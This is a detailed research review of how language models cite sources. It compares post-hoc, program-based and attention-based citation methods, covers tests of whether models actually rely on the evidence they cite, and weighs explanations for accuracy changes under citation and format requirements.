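Their headline comparison favors post-hoc citation. On ALCE, a collection of questions with retrieved passages, the most advanced post-hoc method included 75% of the correct sources and its counterpart 37%. But those are two quite different systems. One searches repeatedly and verifies what it finds, and the other reasons step by step as it cites. A closer match is the pair of simpler methods that share the same search software:

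| Dataset | Correct sources included, same pass | Correct sources included, post-hoc | Citation F1, same pass | Citation F1, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34% | 62% | 32 | 34 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 58% | 78% | 17 | 9 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80% | 81% | 28 | 27 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 70% | 75% | 77 | 67 |

Post-hoc citation included more of the correct sources than same-pass citation on all four datasets, but its citation F1 was lower on three. It was also slower on three, taking 9.1 seconds per question on ALCE compared with 6.5. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation as the default for high-stakes uses, reserving same-pass citation for cases that need very precise checking of single claims.

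Human graders found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of post-hoc responses, whose citations were added after the answer was written, and in 69% of the others. These averages cover all the methods in each group, including the poorly matched ones.

Post-hoc citation without search scored a citation F1 of 88 on ALCE, which looks wrong because post-hoc citation with search scored only 34. Under the published prompt for the no-search version, the model answers and inserts citations in a single response, so that version may not have been post-hoc.

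### Building each sentence from chosen sources

In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan and colleagues took the choice of citations out of the writing step. One of their questions asks whether public schools should teach religious education. Sentence 6 of the source suggests that students examine how religion in school relates to progress in science. Sentence 7 gives an example, the way calculus and trigonometry came into use as Islam advanced. The system turns them into one sentence of the answer like this:

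1. GPT-4o reads the question and the numbered source sentences, then writes a line of code, "fusion(S6, S7)", with an instruction to bring out the historical link between religion and science.
2. A separate call to the model receives only the two sentences and the instruction, and merges them.
3. The system attaches "[6][7]" to the result, because those sentences were the input.

Other operations paraphrase, shorten or copy a sentence, and the model can feed the output of one operation into another. The baseline, ALCE prompting, asks the model for the answer and its citations together. On the same question, it produced a sentence followed by twenty citations, numbered 4 to 23, which few readers would check.

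The record reliably shows what went into each sentence, but an operation can still add something that its input doesn't contain. Between 83% and 96% of the outputs followed from their inputs, depending on the operation and dataset. The record also can't show why the model picked the sentences it used as input. The model may have decided what to say from memory and then looked for sentences that agreed.

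The table compares the two methods when they cite whole documents. MultiNews is a set of news stories to summarize.

| Dataset | Answer measure | Baseline answer | Program answer | Baseline citation F1 | Program citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Exact match | 44.0 | 41.0 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| LFQA | ROUGE-L | 39.4 | 32.3 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
| MultiNews | ROUGE-L | 19.5 | 19.3 | 63.8 | 94.4 |

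Citation quality improves greatly, and every sentence has a source. The baseline left 25% to 40% of its sentences without one.

The 7-point loss on LFQA is weak evidence that the programs' answers are worse. LFQA has only 45 questions, and ROUGE-L gives higher scores to answers that share wording with the reference. The baseline prompt includes a finished answer as an example of style, while the program prompt includes only an example program, so the programs' answers differ in style and are usually longer. When Wan and colleagues had a language model grade correctness instead, the baseline scored 87.5 and the programs 86.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two people who compared 25 answers from each method with the references rated the programs' answers higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8.

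That reassurance doesn't apply to ASQA. The 3-point loss there comes from 948 questions, and the researchers didn't recheck it with the stronger measures. With Llama 3.3 70B in place of GPT-4o, the loss was larger, with the score falling from 51.8 to 46.1.

The method is also slower, taking 12.7 seconds per LFQA question compared with 3.7. It suits only some questions, because merging and rewording sentences can't produce a fact that no sentence states. In the ferry example, getting 38,000 from "41,000 passengers" and "3,000 fewer" requires subtraction. Wan and colleagues say that complex reasoning and multi-hop inference are outside the method's scope, so it can't be used to test whether citing helps with them.

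The model can also use programs to add citations to an existing answer. Given the finished text, it writes a program that would recreate that text, and the sentences in the program become the citations. On LFQA's reference answers, where people had marked the relevant source sentences, this method reached a citation F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for simply prompting for citations. Like any post-hoc method, it leaves the answer unchanged, but the program shows how someone could have written the text rather than how it was actually written.

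### Programs for video

For MuRGAt, Wan and colleagues adapted the idea to video and tested four variants with Gemini-3-Flash. In the "logic" variants, the model writes something like ordinary Python, with loops and counts. In the "narrative" variants, each step produces a sentence of description. A "declarative" program contains the timestamps, while an "imperative" one contains a search query that a separate tool uses to find the moment. All four variants check each step's output against its evidence as they run.

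The table gives the results on WorldSense, with the ordinary methods for comparison.

| Method | Citation grade | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No citations | – | 67.0 |
| Citations in the same pass | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Post-hoc citations | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Logic, declarative | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Logic, imperative | 76.4 | 60.0 |
| Narrative, declarative | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Narrative, imperative | 74.2 | 58.6 |

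On average, the programs scored 9.6 points higher than same-pass citation on citation grade and 7.4 points lower on accuracy. Post-hoc citation achieved half of that improvement in citation grade with no loss of accuracy.

The loss probably occurs because the step that writes the final answer receives only the descriptions from earlier steps and has no access to the video, so it can't use anything those descriptions omit. Mistakes in earlier steps also carry forward. On a question about how many times a high note appears in a clip, the logic program with a search tool collected too many candidate notes and counted them all, while the one that supplied its own timestamps gave the correct answer, two.

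Wan and colleagues report a fall from 90.0% to 84.7% on Video-MMMU. The loss is only 2.1 points if measured from the 86.8% in their main results.

The baselines on ASQA and WorldSense already cite their sources, so the losses there measure the effect of the extra structure and are not further evidence of a reasoning tax. On WorldSense, citing alone lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score only from 67.0% to 66.2%, and adding the programs accounted for nearly all of the total drop.

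### Reading sources from the model's attention

Every layer of a model has dozens of components called attention heads, each of which sets its own attention weights for the parts of the input. The model computes these weights anyway, so software can record them while the model writes an ordinary answer and then use them to work out the citations.

Yan and colleagues built OmniTrace on this idea. It divides the input into units: a text passage, an image, or about one second of audio or video. It then scores each unit for each sentence of the answer:

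1. For every token in the sentence, average the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the model's layers.
2. Add up the weight that falls on the unit, over all the positions it occupies and all the tokens in the sentence.
3. Label the unit as evidence if its total is at least 1.5 times the average of the other units of the same type.

Suppose the seconds of a five-second clip score 0.6, 0.5, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.4 for one sentence. The third second counts as evidence because it scores 2.0 and the other four average 0.5. The first doesn't count, since it scores 0.6 and the others average 0.85. If all five had similar scores, the sentence would get no citation.

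Adding up the weight matters because one second of video occupies hundreds of positions, and each may receive little attention even when the second as a whole receives a lot. In a trial on 1,000 video questions, Yan and colleagues also tried following each token to its single most attended position. About 98% of the time, that position was in the text of the question. Even when they considered only video positions, this method did no better than chance at ranking the seconds that people had marked as evidence.

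To test whether the units OmniTrace chose affect the model's answer, the researchers replaced them with black frames, silence or blank text and measured how much less probable the original answer became. They compared this drop with the drop from hiding the same number of random units. Their benchmark was leave-one-out, which finds the important units directly by hiding each one in turn and takes 16 to 41 extra runs per question. OmniTrace takes no extra runs. On Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the units it chose had 96% of the effect of hiding leave-one-out's choices on video, 77% on audio and 95% on documents.

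Its limits are fairly serious, however:

- **Other models.** The researchers chose the settings on Qwen2.5-Omni. On documents with MiniCPM-o 4.5, OmniTrace had only about a quarter of leave-one-out's effect, and less than half that of simply matching units to the answer by meaning. Training separate weights for the heads raised it to 96%, but this requires many test runs on each new model.
- **Precision.** On video, the unit with the highest score was marked as evidence by people 23% of the time, and a random choice would manage 21.5%. OmniTrace finds the right region of a clip more often than the right second.
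- **Size.** Larger units collect more attention. On documents, a unit's score rose with its length in tokens far more than its measured effect on the answer did.

The passage a model attends to also may not support its claim. If the model misreads a passage, an accurate trace still leads to that passage. And when the model writes a conclusion such as "The total was therefore 38,000", much of its attention may go to the sentences it has just written and little to the source. OmniTrace counts only attention to the source, so it leaves those sentences out.

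*Reading Citations from Attention*, a study of long text documents, uses a single attention head instead of an average over many. To choose it, the researchers sampled 200 examples from *LongCite*'s training data and had the model answer from the long documents in them. A head's score rose when it focused on the sentence that supported the clause the model was writing, and fell when it focused sharply on any sentence while the clause had no support.

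During answering, the method calculates each source sentence's share of the chosen head's attention and subtracts a measure of spread from the largest share. The spread runs from 0, when all the attention goes to one sentence, to 1, when every sentence gets the same amount. A clause gets a citation if the result is above −0.7. If four source sentences have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is about 0.43, so the clause gets a citation. With four equal shares, the result is 0.25 − 1, or −0.75, so the clause gets none.

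The study reports a citation F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 on the *LongCite* questions, higher than the scores for prompting, post-hoc matching or a model trained to cite. SelfCite had reached 77.9 on the same benchmark with extra training. The model is never told to cite, so its answers are the same as in the base condition.

Using attention to locate evidence doesn't always beat a good prompt. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) selected eight attention heads using 90 labeled examples and tested them on long documents with pictures. Their method records attention while the model rereads the document with a finished answer, not while the answer is first being written. The table gives the F1 scores for locating the evidence, all with Qwen3-VL.

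| Method | Text evidence | Image evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain citation prompt | 48.5 | 61.7 | 49.3 |
| Citation prompt adapted from *MAVIS* | 76.4 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Attention from eight heads | 59.6 | 77.6 | 58.2 |

Numbering every paragraph and figure and asking the model for those numbers, as in the *MAVIS* prompt, worked much better for text, while attention worked better for images. Attention was also about seven times as fast as the plain prompt (2.2 seconds per answer against 15.7) because the model doesn't have to write anything.

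All these methods need access to the model's internal weights or activations. Tran et al. and Yan et al. both note that outsiders can't apply them to commercial models available only through an API. Outside developers can still prompt those models for citations or add citations in a second pass, but only the company could offer citations read from the model's attention.

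## Whether models use the evidence they cite

People usually argue that requiring a model to cite makes it go back to its evidence. If that is why citing sometimes improves answers, removing the cited evidence should change the answer or at least make it less probable.

### Hiding the cited evidence

Yan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They reused the procedure from their test of OmniTrace, their attention-based method, but hid the parts of the input that the model itself had cited. They replaced each part with a blank of the same length so that everything else kept its position and time. They then fed the model its own answer again, token by token, and compared how much the answer's probability fell with how much it fell when they hid the same number of random parts.

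Hiding the seconds of audio that Qwen2.5-Omni cited made each token of its answer about 4% less probable than hiding random seconds did. Hiding the same number of seconds chosen by OmniTrace had 3.1 times the effect. On documents, hiding OmniTrace's choices had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited quotes, and on video the two effects were about the same. The model's citations were better than random, but on audio and documents they often missed the parts that the answer depended on most.

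Some of the gap on audio probably arises because about a quarter of the cited answers repeated the example time span in the instruction. Hiding those seconds should do no more damage than hiding random ones, unless the evidence happens to fall there.

MiniCPM-o 4.5 gave the opposite result on two of the three kinds of input. The video seconds and document quotes it cited mattered more than those OmniTrace picked, though the audio it cited mattered less. OmniTrace works poorly on documents with this model, so the document comparison shows little. But hiding the quotes cited for a sentence also made each token of the sentence about 60% less probable than hiding random quotes did, so this model does seem to use the quotes it cites.

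In all three models tested on audio, the seconds the model cited mattered less to its answer than the seconds OmniTrace identified. The gap was a factor of 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which cites least often of the three, 1.5 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, and 1.2 for Qwen3-Omni-30B.

A small fall in probability doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence. Neighboring seconds of video show much the same thing, so a model can use the next second when one is hidden. The replayed answer also contains the model's own earlier sentences, so once a model has written that the ferry carried 41,000 passengers in 2018, hiding passage 1 has little effect on the probability of the sentences that follow.

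A model may also depend on different material from what a person would call the evidence. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) describes a test in which a video agent answers again from scrambled versions of the frames it retrieved. The test compares this answer with one from a second replay with the frames intact, because the agent's answers can vary between replays anyway. Yan and colleagues cite this study as finding that models' sensitivity to missing frames only weakly tracks the moments that people marked as evidence.

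### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, though this figure is easy to misread. It is the published version of their 2024 paper.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on 1,444 real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. This time the model cited the Nixon passage as well as passages 1 and 2.

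They planted phrases in three kinds of passage and counted only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer:

| Passage with the planted phrase | Cases counted | Model cited the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited in the variant where the trick worked best. The test can't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The figure also leaves out 226 cases in which the phrase didn't reappear, and including them in the denominator would lower the rate to 39%. The Nixon example counts as a failure even though the model kept both of its good citations.

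Khan and Bhuyan, who ran the Heath Ledger test, allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to displace the original. That may partly explain why their rate on the same kind of question was only 14.0%, though they also used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. On questions about web text instead of Wikipedia, the rate was 2.9%. These results vary too much for a single percentage to describe how often models cite unfaithfully.

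Khan and Bhuyan also note that the model could have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions, though poorly. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. When they gave the model only an altered passage that was relevant but previously uncited, it still produced the phrase in 57 of 273 cases. When they gave it only the passages it had originally cited, it did so in 111. They had expected almost none from the altered passages and more from the original ones. Most of the altered passages were probably useless as evidence, but a few may have worked as hints, and citing a passage that influenced the answer isn't post-rationalization in the full sense.

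Training a model to answer correctly from evidence may not teach it to cite that evidence faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. No agent cited measurably more faithfully than the original model on any of the four datasets, and one was 3 points worse on web text. On the questions where the original model followed the planted phrase 14.0% of the time, the agents did so 12.8% to 14.7% of the time. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points. However, the agents had to work from fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

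*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) notes that the 57% figure comes from one open model and altered documents. The paper instead tests models on facts from after their training ended. Models can't have memorized these facts, which rules out the main way they could answer correctly without using the evidence.

### What triggers a citation

The planting tests suggest that models often cite a passage because it contains the right words. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B. (Heuss also worked on the planting study.) They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied some activations, the numbers one part of the network passes to the next, from one run into the other. If the copied part affects citing, the model should become more or less likely to write an opening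 bracket instead of ending the sentence.

For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an early layer encodes the fact that "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question. Copying the activation at that one word of the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. We'd expect it to have a strong effect if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The researchers conclude that the decision to cite may run in parallel with answering.

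They also restored more than 90% of missing citations on these questions by amplifying the components involved by 20%, which barely changed how often the answers were correct. These answers each state one fact and then cite evidence for it, so the citation had little chance to affect which fact the model gave.

In *CITECHOICE* (2026), giving a document a more structured layout also made search agents cite it more often. The answers included evidence it shared with other sources about as often as before (up 0.8 points, well within the margin of error), but the agents credited the document for that evidence 3.6 points more often. That result comes from an analysis added after the experiment, and it doesn't show which source the agents relied on.

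### Right answers with wrong or missing citations

Accuracy and citation scores often don't rise and fall together across models, though they should if models answered correctly because they had found and cited the right evidence. In Wan and colleagues' test, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash both scored 86.0% on Video-MMMU with citations, but their citation grades were 41.8 and 56.9.

The component scores don't support Wan and colleagues' suspicion that stronger models invent citations for answers they could already give. Gemini-3-Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini-3-Flash on citation quality, at 67.3 against 64.5. It scored lower on coverage because it cited a source for only 63% of its checkable sentences, compared with 88% for Flash.

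*CiteVQA*, the benchmark of questions about long PDF files, has a larger gap. Ma and colleagues report both an answer score and the share of questions on which a model gave a good answer and also cited suitable evidence:

| Model | Answer score (0–100) | Good answer and suitable citation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

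The first column is an average grade and the second is a share of questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of correct answers with bad citations. Three models have nearly the same answer score, but the share of questions they get right ranges from 17.5% to 76.0% when the citation must also be correct.

Qwen3.6-Plus must have found most of its answers in the documents, even though it then cited the wrong place. Ma and colleagues had removed every question that another large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, could answer without seeing the document, although Qwen3.6-Plus may know some things that model doesn't.

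Ma and colleagues argue that badly drawn boxes don't fully explain the low scores, since slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5% of failures, while wrong pages and wrong elements accounted for 35% to 52%. But a model that is bad at giving coordinates can also miss by a whole page. Liu and colleagues found on the same benchmark that open models located far more of the evidence when they could quote it, so some apparent failures to find evidence are failures to report where it is.

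### Citations for longer chains of reasoning

Citing is claimed to improve answers that require complex reasoning, but these answers also have the least complete citations. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested 18 models on questions with 20 documents each and measured what share of the necessary documents the models cited. It scored only correctly answered questions, so wrong answers couldn't lower the citation score. The table gives the results for four of the models, in percent.

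| Model | RepliQA (one document) | BoolQ-M (one document, yes or no) | NeoQA (several documents) | MuSiQue (two to four steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 91.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 81.4 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 61.6 | 54.3 |

One example question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives the right date but cites only the second document, the reader can't use the citations to check that Kinshasa is the capital. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer, but they more often missed the documents needed for earlier steps and gave too few citations overall.

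Here too, models seem to favor citing text that contains the wording of the answer, and may therefore miss the evidence for earlier steps. Most models did better on NeoQA questions about the time between two events, where neither document contains the answer, than on questions where one document does. But models can cite well without matching words, since nearly all of them had near-perfect scores on BoolQ-M, where the answer is just "yes" or "no".

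Stored knowledge didn't consistently make citations worse, though it is often suspected of doing so. On MuSiQue, models cited more completely when the relevant facts had probably been in their training data. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected the reverse.

Buchmann and Gurevych also disagree with Wallat and colleagues about what a model should do when it already knows the answer. If a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, Buchmann and Gurevych think it should still cite a supporting document so the reader can check the answer. Wallat and colleagues think a citation should show where the answer came from, so the model should either leave the citation out or name its own memory as the source. Buchmann and Gurevych's scores therefore measure how useful the citations are to a reader, and a model may still have used a document it didn't cite.

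### Unfaithful citations that still change the answer

These tests all examine the citation, so they don't show whether requiring one improved the answer. The requirement can help even when the citation is unfaithful. For example, a model might go through the passages again, change its answer because one passage corrects another, and then cite the wrong passage number. The requirement can also make no difference even though the citation is faithful, if the model cites exactly the passage it used but had used the same passage in the base condition.

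Two results look like the first case. Qwen3-VL-Thinking had the largest gain on Video-MMMU but some of the worst citations. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the citing components of Llama-3.1-8B on 6,808 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, but the model cited all the right documents and no others in only about 2% of cases, up from 0.1%. The amplification may have changed more than citing, for instance by making the model attend more closely to the documents in general, so the second result is only suggestive.

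A better test would hide the correct evidence both with and without required citations, and compare how much accuracy falls. If it fell by 10 points without citations and 20 points with them, we'd have good reason to think that citing had made the model rely more on its evidence. Yan and colleagues came close to running this test. They hid the video moments and document quotes that people had marked as evidence, and they had answers from both prompts, including the video answers on which Qwen2.5-Omni lost 17 points when it had to cite. But they report the effect only for answers without citations, and as a change in the answer's probability instead of its accuracy.

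## Explanations for the loss and the gain

Wan and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because the overhead of citing hinders simple retrieval, and that the gain occurs because citing may support complex chains of reasoning. They test neither explanation. Other researchers have proposed different causes, mostly to explain results they already had.

Few experiments with citations can tell these causes apart, so much of the useful evidence comes from studies of two similar demands on a model: answering in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each part of the answer in a named field, and reasoning step by step before answering.

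### Citing as a second task

A model that cites has to keep track of passage numbers or times while it works out the answer. If the two tasks compete for capacity, citing should do the most harm when the model is weak or the question is hard, because answering alone then takes nearly all the capacity the model has. The claimed split is the reverse, with more harm on simple recognition questions, which leave the model plenty of spare capacity.

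Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this idea with JSON on 100 competition math problems. Models reasoned step by step in one condition and filled in a long JSON form in another, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A third prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, which separates the effect of the format from that of longer instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three runs.

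| Model | Step by step | Same content in prose | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On easy school math, no format changed any model's accuracy significantly. On the hard problems, GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of competition. Its accuracy fell 28 points, 19 of them because of the JSON format itself, and none of its answers reached the length limit.

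Sonnet's immunity is less certain than it appears from the table. It scored 93% with the same form in a separate batch, but 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Fan attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same.

"Spare capacity" is also hard to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku solve the same number of these problems without JSON, but only Haiku's performance collapsed with it. Fan points out that Sonnet typically used 94 tokens on problems both models solved, while Haiku used 665, which would leave Sonnet more room for the JSON. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, models that did better on the other hard benchmarks tended to lose less, but the correlation was moderate (0.50).

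A newer and stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a math competition. Ten answers went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right, a difference that is not statistically significant. On a much harder set, where the model got only 29% right, 41 answers got worse and 40 got better. This fits the idea that a second task does little harm when the model would fail anyway.

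The result may not carry over to ordinary citations, which are a much smaller burden than this form. When Fan cut the form down to a single reasoning field plus the answer, none of the four models tested lost more than a point. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 cite either whole chunks of 128 tokens or exact ranges of sentences, and its correctness ratio was 95% in both cases, so citing more precisely didn't lower its correctness further.

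To cite evidence, a model has to search the source, which it doesn't have to do to close a JSON bracket, so JSON tests can't measure how that search affects answers. The video results look somewhat like competition between citing and answering, since the models with the largest losses, Qwen2.5-Omni, Molmo2 and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, are all fairly weak.

### An unfamiliar format

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, meaning that answers with citations differ from the text the models were trained on. They present this as a finding, but the test they offer for it measured only the loss, not its cause. Their later training experiment supports the explanation better, because the loss disappeared once models had been trained on the format.

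But practice would also make a second task easier, so both explanations predict that training helps. An experiment could separate them by varying unfamiliarity and difficulty independently. One condition could require a made-up symbol after every sentence, which would be unfamiliar but easy to write, and another could require footnotes in a familiar style, for which the model would still have to find evidence.

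Research on output formats gives some reason to think that a model's familiarity with a format affects its accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on math, science and logic questions, with answers required in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost nothing on average. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether training on such formats prevented the loss, because the companies don't publish their methods.

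One result is more direct evidence for the training explanation. Developers can enforce a format with software that blocks any token that would break it. Enforcing JSON raised GPT-5.4-nano's math score by 2 points. Enforcing XML lowered it by 59 points because the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. When both models received the same XML prompt, GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5% and the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training concentrated on JSON and did not generalize.

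Most of the open models' loss remained even when the prompt included examples and a full description of the format, so if unfamiliarity is the cause, a few examples aren't enough to fix it.

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test and none in Lee and colleagues' test, but the two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used a simple form. It had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, much like the short form that didn't lower Haiku's score in Fan's study.

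### Running out of tokens

Citations take up space. If a model has a limit on how much it can write, they may push the answer past the end, or leave less room for working it out. This explanation predicts that the loss will shrink as the limit rises. Fan checked that for Haiku and the long JSON form:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
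| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Without JSON, Haiku scored 88.7% at the lowest limit, and none of its answers were cut off. Raising the limit so that the JSON answers fit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points lost, which weakens Fan's argument that the loss shows reasoning competing with format. At the two higher limits, the JSON answers also beat the 80.7% that Haiku scored when it gave the same content in prose, apparently at the lowest limit.

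GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose only from 34% to 36% with the higher limit. The same instruction can therefore lower two models' accuracy by about 30 points each for different reasons, and the reason can't be determined from accuracy scores alone.

No one has run this test with citations. The obvious first case to test is the 17-point loss on video, which was measured under a limit of 512 tokens.

### Structure that leaves no room to reason

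Answers built by programs were less accurate on video questions, and Wan and colleagues suggested that explicit structure "may constrain the model's inherent reasoning flexibility". This is also a conjecture, but studies of formats clearly show how it can happen.

The simplest way a required format can make answers worse is by putting the answer before the reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked models to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so its reasoning came too late to help. A format can also leave out reasoning. In Fan's test, GPT-4o scored 17% when the form had only an answer field and 59% when it also had a reasoning field.

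A milder version of this explanation is that the model still reasons but writes less. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of answers and found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the plain ones. Right answers became wrong least often when formatting hardly changed the length. When the formatted answer was far shorter or far longer, more than 40% of right answers became wrong.

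If this is the problem, the model should do better when it reasons first and formats afterwards. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which software enforces the format. Fan used one prompt that asked for free reasoning followed by JSON, which recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

Lee and colleagues used two separate calls, with similar success. But with thinking switched on, the two-call answers sometimes scored 10 to 15 points higher than plain answers that also used thinking. Copying a wrong answer into another format can't correct it, so the model must have done some of the solving in the second call.

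This explanation fits citations in running text poorly, because the model can still reason in any order and at any length. It fits the program-based systems much better, as well as the document test in which a model stopped showing its arithmetic because it had to fill in data fields.

### Would the loss fall on simple questions?

Tam and colleagues found that strict formats lowered scores on reasoning tasks but often did no harm on classification tasks, and sometimes helped. This is almost the opposite of the claimed split. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, got much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases in JSON mode. They hypothesize that the format limits the possible answers, while free text gives the model more chances to stray from them.

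The reasoning half of that result is weaker than it looks. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school math fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when it answered in a JSON form, but the parser could not read 60% of its JSON answers on that set. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes structured-output tools. According to dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the reply attributed the Llama 3 8B results mostly to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. The article's author finds this criticism compelling, despite the article's title. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

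The newer tests still find the loss mainly on reasoning tasks. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open models, 40 of 48 math comparisons showed a significant loss, while only 7 of 48 comparisons on multiple-choice science questions showed a significant effect in either direction. But two commercial models scored up to 13 points higher on logic puzzles when they had to use a format. Lee and colleagues checked samples of these gains by hand and found that the plain answers mostly contained real reasoning errors. They think the template helped the models apply one constraint after another, which is close to what Wan and colleagues suggest about citations.

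Long answers seem to suffer as well. Asking for LaTeX lowered the rated quality of open-ended writing for all five models tested, by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before grading barely changed the drop, so the writing itself was worse. *LongCite* found a similar pattern: the scores of models prompted to cite fell most on summaries and on requests from real users.

None of this is a reason to expect the loss on recognition questions in particular. But it doesn't rule out such a loss, because citing evidence involves more than following a format.

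### Finding evidence before drawing conclusions

The most common explanation for the gain is that a model required to cite looks for evidence before it infers anything. Zhang and colleagues based this view on reading answers from two versions of the same model, one trained with citations and one without. They judged that the version trained with citations was better at locating evidence and made up less, and they give three examples. They also found that its more correct answers tended to have better citations. But, as with *CiteVQA*, this could be because some questions are easier both to answer and to cite evidence for.

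Research on recall gives this explanation some indirect support. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions without giving them a source, with thinking switched on or off. Thinking helped, although most of the questions needed only a single fact. The researchers then took the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the benefit.

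Writing down related facts can help a model reach the right answer, but answers were more likely to be wrong when the model had invented those facts. If a citation requirement made the facts more accurate, it could improve the answer in a way that ordinary reasoning doesn't.

If this explanation is right, the models that cite best should gain most. But in the video results, one of the worst citers had the largest gain.

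### Keeping track of what the answer has covered

Zhang and colleagues have a second explanation for the gain after training. The source's sentences are numbered in order, so when a model has just cited sentences 1 to 40 of a 300-sentence report, those numbers indicate that most of the report is still unused. In the answers they read, the model trained without citations relied more on the beginning of the document and used the rest only roughly or not at all.

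This should matter most when the answer has to draw on the whole source. Consistent with that, the largest gains from training were on summaries of government reports, though the comparison model was unusually weak. The explanation also concerns trained models, which may have learned to use the numbers in a way that prompted models haven't.

Researchers could test this by giving the sentences random labels, which would still identify each sentence but no longer show its position. If models gain as much from random labels as from numbers, they aren't using the numbers to keep track of position. Timestamps show position too, so a similar test would work with video.

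### Simply writing more

The citation requirement may help only because it leads the model to write out more reasoning. If so, asking for the same reasoning without citations should work equally well. It worked almost as well in the test of ChatGPT on multi-hop questions.

Even meaningless text can make a model's answers more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the phrase worked better than writing it once, so some of the gain came from the extra length. On the first set, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

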